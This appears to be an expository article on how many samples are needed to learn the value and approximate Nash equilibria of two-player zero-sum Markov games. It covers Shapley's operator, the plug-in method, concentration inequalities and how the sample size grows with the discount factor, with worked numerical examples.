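# How many samples it takes to learn an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum Markov game

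## The game, the unknowns and the ways of sampling it

A zero-sum Markov game, or zero-sum stochastic game, is a model of two players with opposed interests who interact over a series of steps. At each step the game is in one of finitely many states. Both players see the state and choose their actions at the same time. The first player receives what the second loses. The state and the two actions determine this amount and the probability of each possible next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. With a single state, it is a matrix game, such as rock-paper-scissors, played repeatedly. If the second player has only one action, it is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one person making decisions under uncertainty. Since the 1990s it has been the basic model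 of competition in reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn good behaviour from data.

Someone who knows the game's payoffs and transition probabilities can compute good strategies for both players. Otherwise, they must first estimate these from observed play and work out how many observations are enough.

### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

*Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games...* (Zhang, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) defines the game by a set of S states, a set of A actions for the first player and B for the second, the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$, the payoffs $r(s,a,b)$ between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The game has SAB triples, each made up of a state and one action for each player.

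A stationary strategy $\mu$ for the first player assigns to each state a probability distribution over the A actions. It may randomise, which makes it mixed, and it ignores the date and everything that happened before the current state. The second player's strategy $\nu$ has the same form. When the players follow $\mu$ and $\nu$ from state $s$, the first player's expected discounted payoff is

$$V^{\mu,\nu}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big),$$

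a number between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The Q function $Q^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)$ is the same expectation when the first pair of actions is $(a,b)$ and the strategies take over afterwards.

Shapley's own games had no discount factor. Instead, play ended with positive probability at every step, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*. Raghavan notes in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* that the two versions are equivalent to analyse. If play stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, the chance that it is still going at step $t$ is $\gamma^t$, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum above. Such a game lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, which is 10 when $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. This average is called the effective horizon, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from it.

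Now fix $\mu$ and let the second player reply as harmfully as possible. The first player is left with $V^{\mu,*}(s)=\min_\nu V^{\mu,\nu}(s)$, and the minimising $\nu$ is a best response to $\mu$. In the same way $V^{*,\nu}(s)=\max_\mu V^{\mu,\nu}(s)$. A pair $(\mu',\nu')$ is an ε-Nash equilibrium if, for every state $s$ and all alternatives $\mu$ and $\nu$,

$$V^{\mu,\nu'}(s)-\varepsilon\;\le\;V^{\mu',\nu'}(s)\;\le\;V^{\mu',\nu}(s)+\varepsilon .$$

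The left inequality limits how much the first player can gain by changing only its own policy, and the right one does the same for the second player. When ε = 0, the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Some authors instead measure the quality of a pair by $V^{*,\nu'}(s)-V^{\mu',*}(s)$, the sum of the two players' possible gains. If that sum is at most ε, the pair is ε-Nash, but an ε-Nash pair may have a sum as large as 2ε. Where the sample size grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, the choice of definition can change the sample size by a factor of four.

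### Shapley's theorem and his operator

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, proved that every such game has a value: for each state,

$$\max_\mu\min_\nu V^{\mu,\nu}(s)=\min_\nu\max_\mu V^{\mu,\nu}(s)=:V^*(s),$$

and both players have stationary strategies that achieve it from all starting states at once. The proof is also a method of computation.

For a matrix $M$, let $\mathrm{val}(M)$ be the value of the one-shot game in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the entry goes to the row player. It is the most the row player can secure on average by randomising, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the column player can hold the row player to exactly that amount. Take any guess $V$ at the values of the states. Shapley's operator $T$ turns it into a new guess by solving one A-by-B matrix game per state:

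$$(TV)(s)=\mathrm{val}\Big(r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s')\Big)_{a,b}.$$

If two guesses differ by at most $c$ in every state, their matrix entries differ by at most $\gamma c$. Changing every entry of a matrix by at most $\gamma c$ changes its value by at most $\gamma c$, so $T$ shrinks distances by the factor $\gamma$. Renault (2019) points out in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* that, by the contraction theorem, $V=TV$ then has exactly one solution.

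That solution is the game value. Suppose the first player uses, in each state, an optimal mix for the matrix built from the solution $V$. Then whatever the second player does, the expected payoff now plus $\gamma$ times the expected $V$ of the next state is at least $V(s)$. Applying this $n$ times shows that the expected payoff over $n$ steps, plus a remainder of at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$, is at least $V(s)$. The remainder goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the first player is guaranteed at least $V(s)$ in expectation. The argument doesn't assume that the second player is stationary, so the guarantee holds even against an opponent who remembers the whole history. The same argument with the players' roles swapped completes the proof.

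A small game shows one step of the operator. It has two states, two actions for each player and $\gamma=1/2$.

| State | Actions (a, b) | Payoff | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | (2, 2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 0 | 1 or 2, each with probability 1/2 |

Start from the guess $V(1)=1$, $V(2)=0$. The top left entry for state 1 is $1+\tfrac12\cdot 1=1.5$. The bottom right entry for state 2 is $0+\tfrac12(\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0)=0.25$. Altogether the two matrix games are

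$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither matrix has a saddle point (an entry that is lowest in its row and highest in its column), so both players must randomise. The value of such a 2-by-2 matrix with rows $(p,q)$ and $(u,w)$ is $(pw-qu)/(p+w-q-u)$. This gives $1.5/2.5=0.6$ in state 1 and $(-0.875)/(-1.25)=0.7$ in state 2, so the new guess is (0.6, 0.7). In these matrix games, each player picks action 1 with probability 0.4 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2.

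A second step gives about (0.655, 0.831), and the iterates settle near (0.747, 0.931). At that point the probabilities of action 1 are about 0.31 and 0.49, noticeably different from those the first step gave.

The iteration usually has to stop before reaching the exact answer. Raghavan gives a two-state game with whole-number payoffs and $\gamma=1/2$ whose value is $(-4+2\sqrt{13})/3$, an irrational number that no finite sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions on the input numbers can produce. This does little harm, because the error after $k$ steps is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an initial error of at most 10, 66 steps bring it below 0.01. Reducing this error takes only more computing time, whereas reducing the error from not knowing the game takes more data.

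### What the learner does not know

The learner is whoever holds the data and must produce an answer. It knows the states, both players' available actions, the discount factor and the range of the payoffs, and it sees the actions both players take. It does not know the transition probabilities, which consist of SAB distributions, each over S states. In the small game, there are eight distributions over two states.

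The payoffs may be unknown too, but Zhang and colleagues leave them out of the estimation, as do Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. If payoffs are deterministic, a single visit to a triple reveals its payoff. If they are noisy, an error of η in every payoff shifts the game value by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, so accuracy ε in the value takes roughly $1/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ observations per triple. The best general bounds for the transitions are larger, with order $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ per triple, so estimating the payoffs as well does not change the order of the total. Zhang and colleagues also separate a reward-aware case, in which the learner can use payoff information to guide its sampling, from a reward-agnostic case, in which it may receive the payoffs only afterwards. The two cases have different lower bounds in A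 and B.

The learner may want either of two things. One is the game value: numbers $\hat V(s)$ within ε of $V^*(s)$ in every state. The other is a pair of strategies that is ε-Nash in the true game. An ε-Nash pair always earns within ε of the value, since

$$V^{\mu',\nu'}(s)-\varepsilon\le V^{\mu',*}(s)\le V^*(s)\le V^{*,\nu'}(s)\le V^{\mu',\nu'}(s)+\varepsilon .$$

The converse is false, because a pair of strategies can have an expected payoff equal to the game's value and still be easy to exploit. Consider a one-state game in which the first player wins 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. Its one-shot value is 1/2. If the first player always picks action 1 and the second picks by tossing a fair coin, the expected payoff is exactly 1/2, but the second player could reduce it to 0 by switching to action 2.

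A theorem about values is therefore weaker than a theorem about strategies, even when their sample-size formulas look alike. Zhang and colleagues prove the same sample size for learning values and for learning strategies with the plug-in method, which solves the estimated game as if it were the true one. For strategies, they also require the solver to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the equilibrium values causes only a correspondingly small change in the strategies it returns.

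### Four ways of getting data

Chen and colleagues divide the field into learning with a simulator, online learning and offline learning. For counting visits, it helps to split the online case into a single unbroken run and a series of restarts, because the two need different arguments.

| Source of data | What the learner controls | Visit counts N(s, a, b) | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator access | the triple at each draw | chosen | draws per triple |
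| One long trajectory | at most the strategies, with no restarts | random, with sum T | transitions, T |
| Repeated episodes of length H | at most the strategies, with a restart every H steps | random, with sum KH | episodes, K |
| Fixed record | nothing | random, but already settled | transitions in the record |

With simulator access, which papers call a generative model, a learner usually draws N next states from every triple, for a total of SABN transitions, and estimates $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$ by the fraction of that triple's draws that landed in $s'$. It may also choose where to draw next based on earlier results, and Chen and colleagues remark that data-efficient learning in games often requires this. The number of draws from each triple then depends on earlier draws, so a proof that treats these numbers as constants no longer applies.

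On one long trajectory, the players' choices and the transitions determine which triples appear. Suppose both players in the small game toss fair coins at every step. In the long run, each triple of state 1 accounts for 3/28 of the steps and each triple of state 2 for 4/28, so a run of 2,800 steps contains about 300 visits to each triple of state 1 and 400 to each triple of state 2. How far an actual run departs from these averages depends on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the trajectory. The rarest triple, whose long-run share is called the minimum occupancy, limits the accuracy of the whole estimate.

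Restarts remove part of this problem. If the strategies stay the same, K episodes are independent repetitions of one experiment, and the number of episodes in which a given triple occurs at a given step follows a binomial distribution. The episodes are no longer independent once the players revise their strategies between them, as they do in most online algorithms.

When the learner has only a fixed record of someone else's play, it can count at the start how often each triple occurs but cannot collect more samples. Some triples may never occur, and the learner then has no samples of them to average, so results in this setting need an assumption about which triples the record covers.

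### Units of sample complexity

The sample complexity of a method is the number of observed transitions that suffices, for any game with the given S, A, B and γ, to achieve error at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. Papers state it in different units, so a comparison that doesn't convert them can be wrong by a factor of SAB or H.

Zhang and colleagues give a total of order $SAB\,(1-\gamma)^{-3}\varepsilon^{-2}$ draws, up to logarithmic factors, or $(1-\gamma)^{-3}\varepsilon^{-2}$ per triple. For games with episodes of length H, Chen and colleagues state the corresponding plug-in theorem with $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ draws for each combination of a triple and a step. There are SABH combinations, so the total is $SAB\,H^4/\varepsilon^2$ transitions. This is equivalent to $SAB\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, because each episode holds H transitions.

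$H$ corresponds roughly to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Each is the largest possible total payoff and measures how far ahead a mistake can matter. The sample total with $H^4$ is still no worse a result than the one with $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$, because the transition probabilities in Chen and colleagues' episodic games may change from step to step, so there are $H$ times as many distributions to estimate.

The form of the bound also depends on the scale of the payoffs. Renault multiplies the discounted sum by $1-\gamma$, as game theorists often do, which keeps all values between 0 and 1. An error of $\varepsilon'$ on that scale is an error of $\varepsilon'/(1-\gamma)$ on the scale used above. Substituting this for $\varepsilon$ in $(1-\gamma)^{-3}\varepsilon^{-2}$ gives $(1-\gamma)^{-1}\varepsilon'^{-2}$, so the same theorem has an exponent of one instead of three on $1/(1-\gamma)$.

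### Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed number of draws

Bounds of this kind rest on a statement about how fast an average settles down. Fix one triple $(s,a,b)$ and a function $V$ on the states with values between 0 and $V_{\max}$. Fix N as well, and draw next states $s'_1,\dots,s'_N$ independently from $P(\cdot\mid s,a,b)$. Hoeffding's inequality, in the form in which Chen and colleagues use it, says that with probability at least 1−δ

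$$\Big|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N V(s'_i)-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)V(s')\Big|\;\le\;V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The second sum appears in Shapley's operator, so the inequality bounds the error in one entry of one matrix game, before multiplication by γ.

If $\gamma=0.9$, so that $V_{\max}=10$, and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.43 for N = 1,000. An error of at most 0.1 requires 18,445 draws. To get that accuracy for all triples at once in a game with 10 states and 5 actions per player, we divide δ among the 250 triples. This raises the logarithm from 3.7 to 9.2 and the requirement to 46,052 draws per triple, or about 11.5 million in total. The number of draws per triple grows by a factor of only 2.5, so the total is large mainly because all 250 triples must be sampled.

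Two easily overlooked conditions are that the function $V$ must not depend on the draws and that N must be a constant. The true game value $V^*$ meets the first condition because it is fixed, though unknown, but a value computed from the same data does not. N is constant when the learner sets it in advance under simulator access. On a trajectory, in episodes or in a record, N(s, a, b) depends on how play unfolds, so substituting it for N under the square root is not valid.

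## From estimated payoffs and transitions to an approximate equilibrium

An equilibrium depends on all SAB matrix entries, but Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in only one. An error in one entry also affects the value of every state from which play can reach that entry. A learner using the plug-in method ignores these errors when computing the equilibrium, so a separate argument has to bound their combined effect.

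### The plug-in method

With simulator access, the method has four steps.

1. Draw N next states from every triple. If payoffs are noisy, record the payoff at each draw too.
2. Let $\hat P$ be the observed fractions of next states, and let $\hat r(s,a,b)$ be the triple's average recorded payoff.
3. Take $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ as the payoffs and transitions of a new game, the estimated game. Starting from $V_0=0$, apply its Shapley operator $\hat T$ repeatedly, so that $V_{k+1}=\hat T V_k$.
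4. Stop after k rounds, solve the S matrix games built from $V_k$, and return both players' optimal mixes as their strategies.

Each matrix game in steps 3 and 4 is a linear program. For a matrix $M$ with A rows and B columns, the first player's optimal mix $x$ and the value $v$ solve

$$\max_{x,v}\; v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x_a M_{ab}\ge v\ \text{ for every } b,\qquad \sum_a x_a=1,\qquad x_a\ge 0 .$$

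The first constraint means that the mix earns at least $v$ against every column. The dual program gives the second player's mix. Filling in the matrix takes little computation when few next states are possible. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, note that the sum over next states needs to include only those reachable from the triple, which are usually far fewer than S. In an estimated game, at most N next states are reachable from each triple.

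After k rounds, $V_k$ is within $\eta=\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ of the estimated game's value $\hat V^*$, but the strategies built from it can lose more than η. Let $\mu$ be the first player's strategy from step 4, and let $\hat T_\mu$ be the operator in which the first player uses $\mu$ and only the second player optimises. Then $\hat T_\mu V_k=\hat T V_k$, and both operators shrink distances by γ. If D is the largest amount by which $\mu$'s guaranteed payoff $\hat V^{\mu,*}$ falls short of $\hat V^*$ in any state, then

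$$\hat V^*-\hat V^{\mu,*}=(\hat T\hat V^*-\hat T V_k)+(\hat T_\mu V_k-\hat T_\mu \hat V^{\mu,*})\;\le\;\gamma\eta+\gamma(\eta+D),$$

so $D\le 2\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.9 the strategy can lose up to 18η. To keep the loss below 0.01, 93 rounds are enough, followed by the final solve. In a game with 10 states, that is 940 small linear programs.

Another possible solver is naive policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating the current pair of strategies and solving the matrix games again. Winnicki and Srikant note that it can fail to converge. An older version converges, but it has to solve a whole Markov decision process in each round. Winnicki and Srikant prove that the naive method converges if the players look enough steps ahead when they update their strategies. At γ = 0.9, their condition requires at least 30 applications of Shapley's operator per round. Thirty rounds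 of plain value iteration already cut the error by a factor of about 24, so value iteration is good enough for a proof about sample size.

### How errors in the model become errors in values

Suppose that every estimated payoff is within $e_r$ of the true one, and that every estimated transition row differs from the true row by at most $e_P$ in total absolute difference:

$$\sum_{s'}\big|\hat P(s'\mid s,a,b)-P(s'\mid s,a,b)\big|\le e_P .$$

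Fix any pair of stationary strategies. Let $r$ and $P$ now stand for the payoffs and transitions averaged over the players' mixes, so that they depend on the state alone. Averaging cannot increase the errors. The pair's value in the true game satisfies $V=r+\gamma PV$, and its value in the estimated game satisfies $\hat V=\hat r+\gamma\hat P\hat V$. Subtracting gives

$$V-\hat V=(r-\hat r)+\gamma(P-\hat P)V+\gamma\hat P(V-\hat V).$$

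The first term is at most $e_r$ in size, and the last is at most γ times the largest entry of $|V-\hat V|$. For the middle term, note that each row of $P-\hat P$ sums to zero, so subtracting a constant from $V$ changes nothing. As $V$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ in size. The middle term is therefore at most $\gamma e_P/(2(1-\gamma))$. Moving the last term to the left-hand side gives

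$$\max_s|V(s)-\hat V(s)|\;\le\; e:=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(e_r+\frac{\gamma\,e_P}{2(1-\gamma)}\right).$$

If a proof does not subtract the midpoint, its bound on the transition term is twice as large, so it requires four times as much data.

There is also an exact version, usually called the simulation lemma. Jamieson, in *CSE 542*, proves it for a single decision maker, and Zhang and colleagues prove the two-player form. With known payoffs,

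$$Q^{\mu,\nu}-\hat Q^{\mu,\nu}=\gamma\,(I-\gamma\hat P^{\mu,\nu})^{-1}(P-\hat P)V^{\mu,\nu},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\hat P^{\mu,\nu}$ gives the probabilities of moving from one triple to the next under the two strategies. The vector $(P-\hat P)V^{\mu,\nu}$ contains the one-step error of each triple. The inverse matrix adds these up along the course of play, with discounting, and each of its rows sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The transition term in $e$ thus has two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$, one because a value can be that large and one because errors accumulate over that many steps.

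The bound can be very loose for a particular game. In the two-state game with γ = 1/2 described earlier, only one triple has a random next state, which is equally likely to be either state. Suppose that 56 of 100 draws from this triple land in state 1. Its estimated transition probabilities are then off by 0.12 in total, and the formula gives $e=0.12$. The game value actually falls by only about 0.001 in state 1 and 0.002 in state 2. The change is this small because the two states' values differ by only 0.18, whereas the formula allows for a difference of 2, and because at equilibrium the players choose this triple only about a quarter of the time they are in state 2.

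### Why the estimated equilibrium is nearly an equilibrium

Let $(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)$ be an equilibrium of the estimated game. If the first player switches to any other $\mu$, then

$$V^{\mu,\hat\nu}\;\le\;\hat V^{\mu,\hat\nu}+e\;\le\;\hat V^{\hat\mu,\hat\nu}+e\;\le\;V^{\hat\mu,\hat\nu}+2e .$$

The first and last steps apply the bound on values to two different pairs of strategies. The middle step holds because $\hat\mu$ is a best response to $\hat\nu$ in the estimated game. The same argument with the inequalities reversed works for the second player, so $(\hat\mu, \hat\nu)$ is a 2e-Nash equilibrium of the true game.

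A stricter measure of quality is the sum of both players' possible gains. The first player can earn at most $\hat V^*+e$ against $\hat\nu$, and $\hat\mu$ guarantees that player at least $\hat V^*-e$, so the sum is also at most 2e, with no extra factor of two. If the solver stops early and its pair has a sum of gains α in the estimated game, the bound becomes 2e + α.

The constant 2 is the best possible. Suppose the game has a single state, where the first player chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and $1/2+2e_r$, and both estimates are $1/2+e_r$. Both actions are then optimal in the estimated game, but always taking the worse one loses $2e_r$ at every step, for a total discounted loss of $2e_r/(1-\gamma)=2e$.

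The argument barely depends on the game being zero-sum or having states. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) uses it for one-shot games whose payoffs come from simulation, and also proves the converse, that every exact equilibrium of the original game is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated one. With enough tolerance, the estimated game's approximate equilibria therefore include all the exact equilibria of the original. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) extends the result to Markov games with any number of players and payoffs that need not sum to zero. One version of its bound depends on the true transition probabilities. Another requires only the sizes of the modelling errors, so someone who has only data can use it.

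### Sample sizes for a fixed number of draws

It remains to find an N that makes the errors small. Take the payoffs as known for now, so that $e_r=0$.

The direct approach is to control every transition row. The total absolute difference between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of states. For one set, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the estimated probability exceeds the true one by $e_P/2$ or more by $\exp(-Ne_P^2/2)$. There are fewer than $2^S$ sets to consider for each row, and SAB rows. With probability at least 1−δ, every row therefore satisfies

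$$e_P\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\big(S\log 2+\log(SAB/\delta)\big)}{N}} .$$

The factor S comes from the number of sets. Substituting this into $e$ shows how many draws bring the value of every pair of strategies within ε:

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma^2\,\big(S\log 2+\log(SAB/\delta)\big)}{2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}.$$

The game value alone needs less. Both values are fixed points, $V^*=TV^*$ and $\hat V^*=\hat T\hat V^*$, so adding and subtracting $\hat TV^*$ gives

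$$\|\hat V^*-V^*\|\le\|\hat T\hat V^*-\hat TV^*\|+\|\hat TV^*-TV^*\|\le\gamma\|\hat V^*-V^*\|+\gamma\max_{s,a,b}\big|(\hat P-P)V^*\big|,$$

where the double bars denote the largest absolute entry. The error in the game value is therefore at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error in the average of one function, $V^*$. That function does not depend on the draws, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with $V_{\max}=1/(1-\gamma)$. Dividing δ among the SAB triples gives

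$$\|\hat V^*-V^*\|\le\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2SAB/\delta)}{2N}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\ge\frac{\gamma^2\log(2SAB/\delta)}{2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough for accuracy ε. Which term one adds and subtracts matters here. Using $TV^*$'s counterpart $T\hat V^*$ instead would leave $(\hat P-P)\hat V^*$ to bound, and $\hat V^*$ comes from the same draws as $\hat P$, so Hoeffding's inequality would not apply.

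Zhang and colleagues prove the same inequality with a constant that requires four times as many draws. Their proof uses only the bound $|V^*| \le 1/(1-\gamma)$, which allows negative values. With payoffs between 0 and 1, $V^*$ is never negative, so the smaller N is enough.

This example uses a game with S = 10 and A = B = 4, which has 160 triples, and sets γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. Values can be as large as 10, so ε = 1 is a tenth of the range. The first row of the table is for noisy payoffs, which are discussed later.

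| What comes within ε = 1 | Sufficient N | Draws per triple | Total draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of noisy payoffs on any value | $\dfrac{\log(2SAB/\delta)}{2(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}$ | about 440 | about 70,000 |
| Game value, with payoffs known | $\dfrac{\gamma^2\log(2SAB/\delta)}{2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ | about 35,500 | 5.7 million |
| Value of every pair of strategies, with payoffs known | $\dfrac{\gamma^2(S\log 2+\log(SAB/\delta))}{2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ | about 60,800 | 9.7 million |

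The last two formulas differ only in that one has $S\log 2$ where the other has $\log 2$. With ten states, controlling whole rows takes only 1.7 times as many draws, because $S\log 2$ is similar in size to the other logarithm. With 1,000 states and everything else the same, the game value takes about 54,000 draws per triple and whole rows take 2.9 million, 53 times as many.

Chen and colleagues stress that values can be accurate even when the estimated transitions are not. In the 1,000-state game, if a true row is spread evenly over all the states, its estimate from 54,000 draws has a typical total error of about 0.11. With errors of that size, $e$ is nearly 5, yet the estimated game value is within 1 of the true value with probability at least 0.95. This is possible because the errors in a row's many small probabilities mostly cancel when they are multiplied by a fixed function and summed.

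Controlling rows has an advantage when the payoffs may change. Zhang and colleagues note that one set of draws can serve several payoff functions if δ is divided among them. For 1,000 payoff functions chosen before sampling, the ten-state game needs about 63,500 draws per triple for all the game values. Controlling rows needs fewer, 60,800, and covers every payoff function with values between 0 and 1, including those someone chooses after seeing the data.

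### Why payoffs are the cheap part

If payoffs are noisy but always between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality for the average payoff gives $e_r\le\sqrt{\log(2SAB/\delta)/(2N)}$ for all triples at once. Dividing this by $1-\gamma$, as in the formula for $e$, leads to the 440 draws in the table.

Errors in payoffs and transitions both accumulate over the effective horizon, but they differ in size at each step. A payoff estimate averages numbers between 0 and 1. For transitions, the relevant average is of $\gamma V^*$ at the next state, whose values can range from 0 to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ because moving to the wrong state can change everything the player earns afterwards. The number of draws needed grows with the square of the range, so transitions need $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as many draws as payoffs, which is 81 times as many at γ = 0.9 and 9,801 times as many at γ = 0.99. Below γ = 1/2,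 payoffs need more draws than transitions, but few applications have so short a horizon.

In practice the learner estimates payoffs and transitions from the same draws. Each draw gives a payoff and a next state, and the payoff plus γ times the value of that state lies between 0 and $1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)=1/(1-\gamma)$. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to this sum shows that about 43,800 draws per triple are enough for the game value when neither payoffs nor transitions are known. That is 8,300 more than with known payoffs, even though estimating the payoffs alone takes only 440, because both errors now have to fit within the same ε and the payoff error takes up a tenth of it.

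### Why an accurate value does not give equally accurate strategies

By the same argument, the 35,500 draws also bring the estimated Q function within 1 of the true one. A strategy computed from it can still lose much more than the error in the estimates. Take a single state with γ = 0.9, where the second player has one action and the first player has two, with payoffs 0.5 and 0.6. Always taking the better action earns 6. If both payoffs are estimated as 0.595, the estimated game's value is 5.95, which is off by 0.05. But a solver may then return the worse action, which earns only 5. The player loses 0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1, which is twenty times the error in the value.

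In general, suppose that an estimated Q function is within $q$ of $Q^*$ for every triple, and that each player solves the matrix game it defines in each state. The mistake in one step costs at most $2q$, and repeating it costs at most $2q/(1-\gamma)$ per player. Corollary 3.4 of Zhang and colleagues applies this to the plug-in method. Let N be large enough for their theorem on values to give accuracy ε, and let the solver return a pair whose value in the estimated game is within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ of the equilibrium value. Solving one more matrix game per state, with that pair's estimated Q function as the payoffs, then gives a $2\tilde\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium with

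$$\tilde\varepsilon=\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon+\frac{9\gamma\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With an exact solver, the two players' possible gains are at most $4\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. To guarantee an ε-Nash pair this way, the learner needs values accurate to $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/4$, which multiplies the number of draws by $16/(1-\gamma)^2$. This is the corollary's extra factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$, which raises the paper's rate from $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$ for values to $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ for strategies.

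In the ten-state game, estimating the value to within 1 bounds the players' gains only by 40, which is useless because no value exceeds 10. Getting a 1-Nash pair this way, starting from the fixed-count bound on the value, takes 1,600 times as many draws, or about 57 million per triple and 9.1 billion in total.

Most of that sample requirement comes from the proof rather than the method. With an exact solver, the corollary's pair is an equilibrium of the estimated game, so the 2e bound applies to the same strategies. Setting $e=1/2$ in the row-based formula shows that about 243,000 draws per triple are enough, or 39 million in total. The corollary's last step uses only the accuracy of the Q function, so it must allow for estimates as far off as 0.595 for a payoff of 0.5. Such errors are unlikely when the learner samples every triple equally often, and the row-based bound accounts for this.

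The row-based bound has the factor S instead. With four actions per player and the other settings unchanged, the two routes need about the same number of draws at 9,000 states, and beyond that the corollary's route needs fewer. Avoiding both factors is hard because the shortcut used for the game value relied on $V^*$ being fixed before the draws, whereas the true value of the returned strategies depends on the draws that produced them. The smooth solver that Zhang and colleagues require for their $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$ rate on strategies handles this dependence without adding the factor S to the number of draws per triple.

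## How the sample size grows with the discount factor

With Hoeffding's inequality, the sample size for learning the game value grows as the fourth power of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. The sample size for learning strategies grows as the fifth power in the corollary of Zhang and colleagues. A more careful argument lowers both to the third power, and no method can do better. Going from $\gamma = 0.9$ to $\gamma = 0.99$ multiplies the draws per triple by 100,000 under the fifth power, by 10,000 under the fourth and by 1,000 under the third.

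The fourth power comes from assuming the worst case at every step. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a next state whose value is equally likely to be 0 or $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the rest of the proof assumes that this happens at each step. But a state can have the value $1/(1-\gamma)$ only if every later payoff is 1, and the value 0 only if every later payoff is 0, so no uncertainty remains after the first such step and the worst case cannot happen again.

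### Bernstein's inequality

To use this fact, a proof needs a bound that depends on how much the next state's value actually varies. Write $\mathrm{Var}_{s,a,b}(V)$ for the variance of $V(s')$ when $s'$ is drawn from $P(\cdot\mid s,a,b)$. For a fixed function $V$ with values between 0 and $V_{\max}$, and a fixed N, Bernstein's inequality states that with probability at least 1−δ

$$\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'\mid s,a,b)-P(s'\mid s,a,b)\big)V(s')\Big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}_{s,a,b}(V)\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{2V_{\max}\log(2/\delta)}{3N}.$$

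The variance cannot exceed $V_{\max}^2/4$, and at that maximum the first term of Bernstein's bound equals Hoeffding's bound. The second term shrinks as $1/N$, so it matters little when $N$ is large. With $V_{\max}=10$, $N=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, Hoeffding's bound is 0.43. If the variance is 1 instead of its maximum of 25, Bernstein's bound is 0.11.

### How variances add up along a path

Fix a pair of strategies $(\mu,\nu)$. Let $\Sigma(s,a,b)$ be the variance of the total discounted payoff when play starts from the triple $(s,a,b)$ and follows the pair afterwards. The total is the payoff now, which is fixed, plus γ times the total from the next state on. Part of the variance comes from not knowing which state comes next, and part from what happens after that. Separating the two gives an equation like the one for values:

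$$\Sigma\;\ge\;\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V^{\mu,\nu})+\gamma^2P^{\mu,\nu}\,\Sigma .$$

Zhang and colleagues write this relation with an equals sign, which is exact when both strategies are pure. If the players randomise, their own choices add variance that the right-hand side leaves out. The proof still works, because it needs only the inequality.

Substituting the relation into itself repeatedly gives

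$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{2t}(P^{\mu,\nu})^t\,\mathrm{Var}(V^{\mu,\nu})\;\le\;\frac{\Sigma}{\gamma^2}\;\le\;\frac{1}{4(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The last step holds because the payoffs after the first step sum to between 0 and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and the variance of a bounded quantity is at most a quarter of its squared range. The weighted sum of the variances over all steps therefore has the same upper bound as the variance of a single step. The weights $\gamma^{2t}$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, so the weighted average variance per step is at most $(1+\gamma)/(4(1-\gamma))$. At γ = 0.99 this is about 50, whereas a single step can have a variance of 2,500.

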